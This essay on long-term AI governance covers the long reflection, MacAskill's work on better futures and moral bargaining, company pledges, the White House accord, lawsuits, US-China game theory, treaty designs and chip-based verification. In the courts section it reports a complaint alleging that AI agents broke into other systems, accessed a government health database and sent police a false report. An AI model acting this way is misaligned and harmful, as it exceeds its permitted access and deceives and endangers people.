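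Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that a society can't just postpone irreversible change. Many small choices about work, family and technology add up within decades to changes that nobody could reverse without unacceptable losses. To prevent them for centuries, a worldwide power would have to interfere with ordinary life far more than it would to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. Hanson warns that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block it and the regime might last forever. If 50 groups each had a 90% chance of agreeing to stop and decided independently, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 0.5%.

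Ord's version of the long reflection is less restrictive than the one Hanson attacks. It requires only that people have enough confidence in their broad aims before each step that could lock in much of the future. Ordinary life and most innovation could continue while they reflect. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Some defenders of the idea suspect that the disagreement is really about values, since Hanson seems to care less than they do whether distant descendants share present ideals.

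The narrower version avoids much of the need for worldwide suppression but offers less protection. Governments could detect and stop a spacecraft leaving to claim another star, but they could hardly stop millions of families from gradually handing their children's upbringing to AI. By the time philosophers had finished their work, the people meant to act on it might no longer care about it. A long reflection can therefore restrict ordinary change heavily, at the risk of tyranny, or permit it and accept that values will drift.

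Security and reflection may also be hard to separate. EA Forum's *Long reflection* notes that making humanity safe may require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement or enhancing human minds, the same decisions people meant to postpone. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. Science gives people practice at discovering that they were wrong, so a society that stopped experimenting might get worse at recognising its mistakes.

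### Surviving and flourishing

The long reflection makes sense only if what people do after securing survival matters a great deal. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, MacAskill argues that it probably matters more than survival. Let $S$ be the chance that humanity survives, and $F$ the average value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the best that people could achieve. The expected value is $S \times F$. If $S = 80\%$ and $F = 10\%$, the expected value is 8%. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, while making the future as good as possible would raise it to 80%.

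The result depends on $F$ being low. MacAskill once put $F$ below 1% and now puts it at 5–10%, according to *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought. These are personal judgments, since there are no other civilisations to average over.

His reason for a low figure is that the best futures may be a narrow target. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* argues that a civilisation could be rich, free and peaceful and still lose most of its potential value through a single error, such as creating vast numbers of digital minds and mistreating them. People already slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, which many of them would regret if chickens suffer as much as they appear to. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore reject "easy eutopia", the view that a wide variety of futures would be nearly as good as possible even if nobody aimed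 for them.

Suppose the value of the future depends on ten separate moral questions, and people get 80% of the way to the best answer on each. If the value is the average of the ten scores, it is 80%. If the scores multiply, because falling short on one question reduces the value of success on the others, it is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. Readers who think widespread health, freedom and happiness amount to most of what matters would use a figure closer to 80%, and would then find survival much more important than MacAskill does.

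Even if $F$ is low, working on survival might be better. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* reports that he considers doubts about tractability the strongest argument against his position. In the example above, the potential gain from flourishing is 36 times the gain from survival, 72 points against 2. But if the same effort would achieve 10% of the gain from survival and only 0.1% of the gain from flourishing, working on survival would still do more good. People know roughly how to make a pandemic less likely, but it is much less clear how anyone now alive could improve the values of a civilisation a million years from now.

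### Could everyone come to agree?

A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought compares it to flight, where very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim for the ones that do. One way for humanity to hit the target is convergence, in which most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it.

People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable. But these are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences both want better hospitals today. If they had the technology to redesign minds, the first might create minds that feel endless bliss but have hardly any preferences, which the second would consider a waste.

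Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and bad reasoning. People could also choose advisers that help them get whatever they already want, as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Extreme wealth might make people more generous, because selfish wants are usually satisfied sooner than altruistic ones, but some selfish wants, such as owning more galaxies than a rival, are never fully satisfied. So far, billionaires give away only around \$50 billion a year, about 6% of the \$800 billion that their \$16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5% return.

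Forethought's main argument has two cases. If there is an objective moral truth, it will probably strike people as strange, and they may not want to follow it. They may even avoid learning it, as some people avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity. If there is no such truth, people who reflect from different starting points have no particular reason to reach the same view. Even two utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of an enormous range that nobody has yet had.

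The first half of this argument is speculative, since nobody knows what an undiscovered moral truth would be like. The second half is more convincing, but it matters only if the target is narrow. If many views approve of much the same futures, people can disagree about the details without losing much.

### Bargaining between moral views

Groups that never agree might still trade, and Forethought considers this the most likely way to reach a nearly ideal future. Suppose two groups own the Milky Way and all the other galaxies that people can reach. The larger group owns 90% of everything and the smaller owns 10%. The larger group wants good lives of a familiar human kind, close to home. It gives 95 points to a future in which it has the whole Milky Way, 5 more if it also has all the other galaxies, and proportionally fewer for smaller shares. The smaller group are total utilitarians, who want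 as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. They give practically all their 100 points to the other galaxies, because the Milky Way is such a tiny part of the whole.

| | Each keeps its share of everything | The larger group takes the Milky Way, the smaller takes the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 90 | 95 |
| Smaller group | 10 | About 100 |

Both groups gain, and each gets nearly everything it wants. The terms are still open to negotiation. If the larger group keeps a fraction $x$ of the other galaxies, it scores $95 + 5x$ and the smaller group scores $100(1-x)$, so any $x$ below 0.9 leaves both better off than without a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, here

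$$(5 + 5x)(90 - 100x).$$

This product is largest at $x = 0$, the deal in the table. A more aggressive bargainer could demand nearly 90% of the galaxies and leave the utilitarians hardly better off than before.

The trade works because the groups want different things. If both wanted as many galaxies as possible, every galaxy one gained would be a loss to the other, and both could gain only by creating something they both valued, such as a society whose members were blissful and wise. Similar views can therefore be the hardest to reconcile, as with two believers in different gods, who may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

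How well the correct view does in a bargain therefore depends partly on how many rivals also want unlimited resources. Forethought roughly guesses that altruists would be ten times as common among people who want unlimited resources as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were such an altruist, altruists would still make up only one in a hundred of those competing for the distant galaxies.

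Bargaining also creates an opportunity for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care give up resources. If a unit of resources spent on cruelty does 100 times as much harm as a well-spent unit does good, using 1% of all resources to carry out threats does slightly more harm than the other 99% does good. Bargaining can also fail if only a few people hold power, because the correct view may have no supporters among them, or if a majority bans what a minority values most. The institutions that exist before bargaining starts therefore matter a great deal.

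### Viatopia and criteria for policy

MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes that humanity first aim for what he calls a viatopia. This is a temporary stage that puts a society on course for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. People can often recognise a good intermediate step without knowing their destination. A teenager with no career in mind still benefits from an education, and lost hikers climb to higher ground to look around.

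MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims for one ideal society, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. He rejects the first because past utopias now look appalling. He thinks the second doesn't help people decide whether to speed up AI for its cures or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. His provisional list starts with things that would help a society whatever its goals, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war and to trade. He adds conditions that help people choose well, including open options, reflection on values, debates in which better arguments tend to win, and enough stability to protect all this. The long reflection is one possible viatopia.

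The list is less neutral than it looks. A religious community that believes it has the truth may see no benefit in keeping options open, and may regard constant reflection as a threat to its children's faith. MacAskill would presumably answer that such a community should be humble about its beliefs, but that answer already favours one side. Keeping options open also conflicts with stability, because it leaves a society free to make bad choices.

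In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to stay neutral by describing how priorities should change. For someone who gives an objective such as economic equality a weight $X$ today, they ask what weight $f(X)$ that person should give it if superintelligence is coming. They call this a vector field because it assigns a direction of change to each starting position. They look for changes that most political outlooks would share and group the resulting criteria under four headings.

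| Heading | What good policy would secure |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Safe superintelligence, soon enough to benefit people now alive; good safety techniques; drastic measures if nothing else would prevent catastrophe; little chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | A share of the benefits for everyone exposed to the risk; at least a little for a wide range of values; no needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power |
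| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds that can feel; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; the ability to act fast, or to slow events down; rules that can adapt |

The argument about benefits starts with a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If someone builds superintelligence, she is exposed to the danger without her consent, so fairness requires that she also share the gains. The population criteria are there because software is easy to copy. If digital minds could vote, whoever made the most copies could win an election. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or let people in effect buy votes.

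The most original criterion is Bostrom and colleagues' "epsilon-magnanimity", a guarantee of at least a little generosity. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would give everyone alive an income of \$40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. A sufficiently rich state might be able to end poverty everywhere with 0.1% of its output. At that level of wealth, the difference between giving nothing and 0.1% matters far more than the difference between 0.1% and 10%. This resembles the trade over galaxies, except that the weaker party doesn't need anything to bargain with.

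Some of the criteria conflict. Drastic measures against catastrophe might include worldwide surveillance or a singleton, which would concentrate power and so conflict with the criterion of continuity. The method shows which considerations become more important, but not how to trade them off.

### A generation that is sure it is right

A generation that had ended war and poverty, agreed about ethics, and believed its values were correct might have the means to fix them permanently. If it cared only about avoiding ruin, it might well do so, because a permanent order could prevent future wars. If it wanted to reach a stated good, it would have even more reason to, since its descendants might abandon that good. If it wanted to keep options open, it would refuse.

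Let $c$ be the chance that the generation's values are right, $q$ the chance that its descendants will have the right ones if it waits, and $d$ the chance that waiting ends in ruin. If a future with the right values is worth 1 and one with the wrong values is worth $v$, the generation should wait when

$$(1-d)\,\bigl(q + (1-q)\,v\bigr) > c + (1-c)\,v.$$

With $v = 0.1$, $c = 50\%$ and $q = 70\%$, waiting is better if its risk of ruin is below about 25%. If $c$ is 95%, no amount of reflection can justify a risk above 4.5%. So the decision depends mostly on whether the generation's confidence is warranted.

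Forethought argues that a generation isn't justified in fixing its values for the future, because members of every past generation have been sure of their own ideal society and wrong in ways that were obvious to their descendants. If the rulers of Europe's colonial empires had been able to fix their values in 1700, they would have made slavery permanent. This record is a good reason for doubt, but it proves less than it seems to, because people now alive got their values from the same history and so naturally think that values have improved. If moral views only change and never get closer to a truth, later disapproval doesn't show that anyone was mistaken. But then a generation that wants to fix its values can't claim they are correct either, and its only remaining reason is a wish to impose its preferences on everyone who comes later.

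Hanson's account of drift weakens the case for waiting. If later generations change their values without having learned anything, $q$ may be no higher than $c$, and waiting adds risk without benefit. A supporter of viatopia would reply that people should improve $q$ directly, through better institutions for debate and reflection. But lock-in would make Hanson's problem worse in one respect, because a single permanent culture leaves no rival cultures that could do better.

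Bostrom and colleagues set criteria that count against fixing everything. They want rules that can adapt, and they take wisdom to include enough humility to change one's mind about fundamental matters. If the generation did go ahead, epsilon-magnanimity would require it to leave some resources to people with other values. It could also bargain with dissenters and let them try other ways of life in distant galaxies. Part of the future might then still go well even if the generation turned out to be wrong, provided the agreement stopped the dissenters and the majority from threatening each other.

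The generation could instead make only a few prohibitions permanent. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abandon the protection of human dignity or the principle of democracy, although Germans could still replace the whole document. A permanent ban on slavery or torture would rule out few futures that anyone would later want, whereas a detailed account of the good life would rule out nearly all of them. But people would still have to interpret even a small set of permanent rules, and the generation and its descendants might disagree about whether switching off a digital mind is murder.

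A generation that decides to wait also has to prevent any group within it from locking in its own values first, so it needs institutions that can stop even the most powerful governments and companies.

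## Who could set limits and carry them out

A body that limits AI needs the power to bind the leading developers, the will to use that power, and some right to decide for people who did not choose that body. The candidates range from the companies themselves to institutions that do not yet exist. At present, the two governments with the most power over AI are reluctant to slow it, while many of the governments most willing to act have few frontier developers to govern.

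### Companies

AI companies have the most direct power, because an executive can stop a training run with one instruction. A company also needs nobody's permission to halt its own work, whereas continuing exposes outsiders to a danger they never accepted. But no company can halt its rivals. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, described a race in which even worried developers fear that if they slowed down, competitors would keep going.

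From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company's defenders can argue that pausing alone would only let less careful developers take the lead. That is true only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it, and the company isn't a neutral judge of that.

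If every developer followed the new rule, at most one would pause at a time, because only one company can have a clear lead, and it could start again once the others caught up. Companies would achieve more if each promised to pause as long as all the others did, but such promises depend on trust. If a company thinks each of four rivals has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four keep it is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. A one-in-three chance that at least one rival is secretly racing may be enough to make the company race too.

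Companies that make such a deal also risk breaking competition law. America's Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, which may include a joint promise to withhold better products. Safety is a weak defence. A society of American engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that the cheapest bidder might design dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. It held that Congress had chosen competition and that judges could not exempt an industry because they considered competition dangerous. Companies could more easily defend a shared testing standard than an agreement to stop training, because they would still be competing to build models that pass.

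Companies have lawful ways to limit development together, but most require government action. They may lobby together for a law that slows them all. Congress could exempt them from antitrust law, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president approve some agreements among competitors for national defence. European law is more flexible, since it permits agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition. In 1999 the European Commission allowed nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to carry out their own agreement to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. The Commission could estimate how much customers would save on electricity, but the benefits of delaying an AI model are harder to estimate.

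A joint pause is also harder to justify than a pause by one company, whose customers can go elsewhere. If every company stops, a few unelected executives have decided when everyone else will get new tools and medicines.

### Governments

A national government can impose legal limits on every developer in its territory, and an elected one has the ordinary right to stop some residents from endangering others. The United States matters most because so many of the leading companies are American. Its government can also act quickly. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two powerful Anthropic models, which forced the company to disable both. The controls restricted use rather than development, but they show that officials can sometimes act without a new law.

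President Trump has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September he and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers write that they "believe" each company "should" put in place four layers of control, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking "in unintended ways"
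- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same checks
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

A former official negotiated binding agreements with companies for CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the official argues that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from the Accord, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a promise worded that way. The Accord uses the firmer "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards and best practices. The official also finds the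 Accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023 from seven companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, and announced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

The signers write that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. This clause is stronger than the criticism suggests, because a regulator might argue that a company which ignored such a public commitment had deceived its customers. But a company could satisfy the commitment with little effort, because the signers did not agree on a common auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. None of the four layers sets a level of capability at which a company must stop, so the Accord does not limit development. The signers say it "may make sense" to turn the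 steps into law later.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up Trump's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". CBS News quoted the president that month as ruling out "putting on brakes", and he wants to keep America ahead of China. His administration does not entirely agree. Miotti reports that Vice President J.D. Vance has told AI companies "if you’re building Frankenstein, stop".

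Congress may become more willing to act. The Democrats won back control in the November elections and stress the need for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The new Congress convenes in January 2027, but Trump can veto its bills until his term ends two years later. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need the support of many Republicans. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump wants to sign. Committees could also compel executives to testify without his consent.

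Other governments already have binding rules. Under its AI Act, the European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be \$1.5 billion for a company with \$50 billion in sales. It can also order the provider to withdraw a model from the European market. But these powers would largely not apply to a model trained in Texas and used only inside the company that developed it. American states are closer to the laboratories. California can fine large developers up to \$1 million for each violation of its rules on safety plans and incident reports, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. In *The Myth of Inevitability*, the legal scholar Rubenstein (2026) argues that unless Congress acts, the states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

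### Courts

Judges can restrict companies without a new law if somebody brings a case. On 12 November four non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing more capable systems. They also want to stop AI from conducting or directing research into such systems on its own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

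Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out the case in roughly these steps.

1. The companies' agents have already broken into other people's systems, gained access to an Australian government health database and sent the Philadelphia police a false report.
2. The companies don't fully understand their models and have no reliable way to control them.
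3. Their own leaders warn of catastrophe. Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%.
4. The danger grows as the models become more capable, so a court should stop the companies from making them more capable.

The law behind the claim lets a California court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices, but private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property. The non-profits argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Their argument is serious because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023.

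The last step is the hardest to win, because a judge who agreed that the break-ins were unlawful could order better containment, which would address the proven harm without limiting development. The executives' warnings help the plaintiffs, but the 25% figure is a personal estimate, not a measurement. The complaint also cites Anthropic's filing for its share offering, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Companies face penalties for misleading investors, so such a statement is more credible than a remark in an interview, though lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of in these filings.

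Several states want narrower orders. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and in October eight other states sued to stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* quotes OpenAI's response to Florida that policies should apply to the entire industry, "not just one company". OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but an order against it alone would leave its rivals free to overtake it. The San Francisco suit largely avoids this problem within the United States. A court order would also spare the companies an agreement that might break competition law, but it would not cover Chinese developers.

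Judges get their authority from laws that elected legislatures passed, and they hear both sides of a case, but they hear only the parties. Phil Aroneanu, whose group is the lead plaintiff, wants a freeze until the American people "have a say and a stake" in the technology, as quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. A permanent order would give that say to one judge, so a temporary freeze lasting until legislators had voted on the question would fit his argument better.

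### Two powers

No institution in the United States or China can set limits for the other country. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Axios reported that the Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The reporting channel could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither government has accepted any limit.

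Beijing has rejected Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown, and a country that is behind has good reason to be suspicious of it. To China, a rule that treats both countries equally can look like a way to preserve America's lead. If China is seven months behind, as Finke estimated, and both countries halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but China needs fourteen months to reach America's current level. Amodei would also keep the export controls on chips.

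The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, nevertheless argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. A small model of such a game shows what the governments would have to believe. Let $A$ be what a country gains by racing while the other holds back, $C$ what it would lose in a catastrophe, and $p$ the chance that its racing causes one. If the other country holds back, it should do the same when

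$$pC > A.$$

If a catastrophe would cost 200 times as much as the advantage is worth, restraint is better whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5%.

If the other country is already racing, a catastrophe may happen anyway, so holding back removes only the extra risk $q$ that a second racer adds. It also means falling behind, a loss of $B$, so it is worthwhile only if $qC > B$. With $p$ at 5%, $q$ at 0.3% and $B$ equal to $A$, each country should hold back if the other does and race if the other races. Mutual restraint is then stable once both have reached it, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual racing is stable too. The case for restraint therefore works only for governments that take the danger seriously and can tell what the other side is doing. Trump's public statements suggest that he thinks $p$ is low or $A$ is very high.

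### Many states

Governments outside the two powers have tried to act together. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the supporters, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

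The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore a new institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI crosses defined thresholds of capability. The statement is not binding and sets no thresholds. It also does not ask anyone to slow research, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

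Eighty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Delhi Declaration at a summit in India in February. Its principles include transparency, human oversight of critical decisions and fair access to chips and other infrastructure. Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) reports that about a dozen countries, including the United States, refused to sign until the drafters added a clause making the guidelines voluntary.

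Smaller states have some leverage through access to their markets. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil join the European Union in letting companies into their combined markets only after independent audits and testing before release. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their argument, adds that more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call for coordination by late October. A company might accept an audit to keep several large markets, but it is much less likely to give up superintelligence, which it may expect to be worth more than any market.

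The German organisation AlgorithmWatch thinks a new agreement is a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments have lost control of companies rather than of a technology. He says a treaty would take years, while European law and existing laws against hacking could bind the companies now if officials threatened executives with prison and firms with fines in the billions. His argument is persuasive for hacking, which is already illegal, but a company that trains a dangerous model securely may break no existing law until something goes wrong.

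### Inspectors, audits or a single developer

Stubb personally prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which OpenAI also took as a model in 2023. Founded in 1957, the agency sends inspectors to check that governments aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council but has no force of its own, and any of the Council's five permanent members can block a response.

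The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a limited model for AI because it requires full inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the sites they choose. An AI agency would have to begin with the countries that are furthest ahead, which are also the ones best able to refuse. It could inspect them only with their consent, which they could withdraw.

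Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) argues that governments can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Companies would keep building AI, so governments would give up less than if they handed development to someone else. This approach would depend on auditors being able to recognise a dangerous step before a developer takes it.

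A more drastic design would end the race by leaving only one developer. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Member states would jointly run one highly secure laboratory and forbid all other development of advanced AI, partly through caps on compute. Narrow systems would remain legal, and members would share the benefits. The laboratory could slow down without the fear of rivals that defeats voluntary pauses. But if it made a serious mistake, no competitor could show a safer way, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Miotti now argues for banning superintelligence outright.

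Governments have considered such a monopoly before. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. America would have kept its bombs until the system of control was working, and the Soviet Union would have had no veto over punishments. The Soviet government refused and tested its own bomb three years later. A consortium for AI would face the same dispute about who gives up what first. If American companies kept their best models while China opened its laboratories, Chinese leaders would object for much the same reason.

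### What opinion surveys show about consent

When governments won't act, supporters of limits often appeal to the public. Surveys by the AI Policy Institute, Gallup, the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group ControlAI have all found majorities in favour of caution. YouGov carried out the polling for ControlAI and the AI Policy Institute.

| Survey | Sample | Question, in substance | Result |
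|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | 1,001 American voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible? | 80% keep rules, 9% go fast |
| ControlAI, 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Ban the development of AI smarter than humans? | 60% in favour |
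| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% only once proven safe, or never |

Sampling error is too small to explain these results. With a random sample of 1,001 people, the 72% figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The wording of the questions matters more. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it is safe with people who never want it, so it doesn't show how many support a permanent ban. Gallup's question is the most informative because it includes a drawback. But that drawback, "more slowly", is vague, and people might answer differently if it were a delayed cancer treatment or a Chinese lead. Three of the four organisations also campaign or advocate for stricter policy, which is a reason to read their questions carefully.

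Answering a poll isn't the same as consenting. Respondents have a few seconds to think, hear no opposing argument and bear no responsibility for the outcome. A majority also can't consent on behalf of a patient who would rather take the risk. But the surveys are stronger evidence against developers' claims of public support than for any particular limit. A company that claims the public supports racing ahead has to explain why only 8 or 9% of Americans choose speed. A legislator can reasonably take the same figures as permission to debate a limit, hold hearings and put the details to a vote.

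### People without a voice

Americans and Chinese make up about a fifth of the world's population. If their governments decide between themselves whether to set limits, the other four fifths will live with the result without having voted for anyone who made it. Many political philosophers hold that people should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them. On that principle, an agreement between the two governments would be illegitimate even if it were wise, and so would a decision by both to race each other.

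One answer is to give outsiders a share of the benefits, as Bostrom and colleagues proposed for the girl in Azerbaijan. The Delhi Declaration's promise of fair access to chips is a modest version of this. A share is worth having, but it compensates people for a decision without giving them a say in it. A UN institution would give them a formal say. But if every country had an equal vote, a state with a few thousand people would have as much influence as India, with 1.4 billion. The leading states would also probably refuse to join a body that could outvote them, so the fairest design may have the least power.

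Future people can't take part in setting limits, so someone living has to speak for them. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who reviews public bodies and advises them but can't overrule them. Hungary appointed a similar commissioner in 2008 and merged the office into a general ombudsman's four years later. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court found part of a climate law unconstitutional because it left too much of the burden to the years after 2030. The successful claimants included young people who expected to live through those years, so the case did not depend on rights for the unborn.

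Another argument for limits is that they take less choice away from future people than a catastrophe would, since a later generation can repeal a ban on superintelligence but nobody can reverse extinction. People alive today can't ask their descendants what they want, but they can leave the choice open. The argument is strong for a temporary limit, but it leaves out people alive now who die waiting for a cure and never get to reconsider. It also assumes that later generations could repeal the ban, which might be difficult if an international authority strong enough to enforce it did not want to give up its power.

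## How compliance could be checked and breaches answered

A government that limits its own AI companies will want to know whether its rivals are limiting theirs, and to be able to respond if they aren't. Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping an agreement, and enforcement means preventing, stopping or punishing a breach. Most proposals base both on compute, because AI chips are expensive physical objects that inspectors can count. Data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI progress, are information that one person can carry out of a building on a memory stick.

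Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but a modern chip plant is too large and complex to build in secret. The chips also need a lot of power. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes.

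### Three ways to cheat

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that inspectors must control every collection of chips large enough to break an agreement. (GPUs are the kind of chip most AI developers use.) A cheat could acquire new chips that nobody tracks, keep old chips that nobody finds, or misuse chips that inspectors already monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared focus more on the misuse of monitored chips than on untracked or hidden ones.

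They also consider each safeguard's "enforcement breaking point", which is the limit on compute, or the equivalent cluster size, below which the safeguard would fail. A safeguard that can detect a large cluster may miss a small one.

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI, monitors would follow each new chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a declared data centre. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this kind of tracking to keep working even if the limit on compute falls a long way. In the worst case, governments could close the few plants involved.

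Each member would have 120 days to bring every existing cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site and register its location and serial numbers. Members would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but the owner of a small cluster might have to send it to a bigger centre and use it over the internet. Broken chips would count until officials certified their destruction. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster that small would need at least two years to reach the treaty's training cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, and because few individuals own \$500,000 worth of AI chips.

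### How small a data centre can inspectors find?

Nobody has a complete list of existing chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million chips would remain untraced even after more work. If each were as fast as an H100, these chips working together could in principle perform $10^{24}$ operations in about 42 minutes. An inventory that is 95% complete can therefore still miss enough chips to break the cap many times over.

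Searchers can look for the buildings instead, which they can identify mainly by their cooling equipment. The table's figures rest on the assumption that each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second.

| Cluster, in H100s | Power | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Time to $10^{27}$ FLOP | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | About 800 years | None; it fits in a 12-metre container |
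| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | About 80 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years | Large cooling plant on an unusually small building |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 9.5 months | Enormous cooling plant and power supply |

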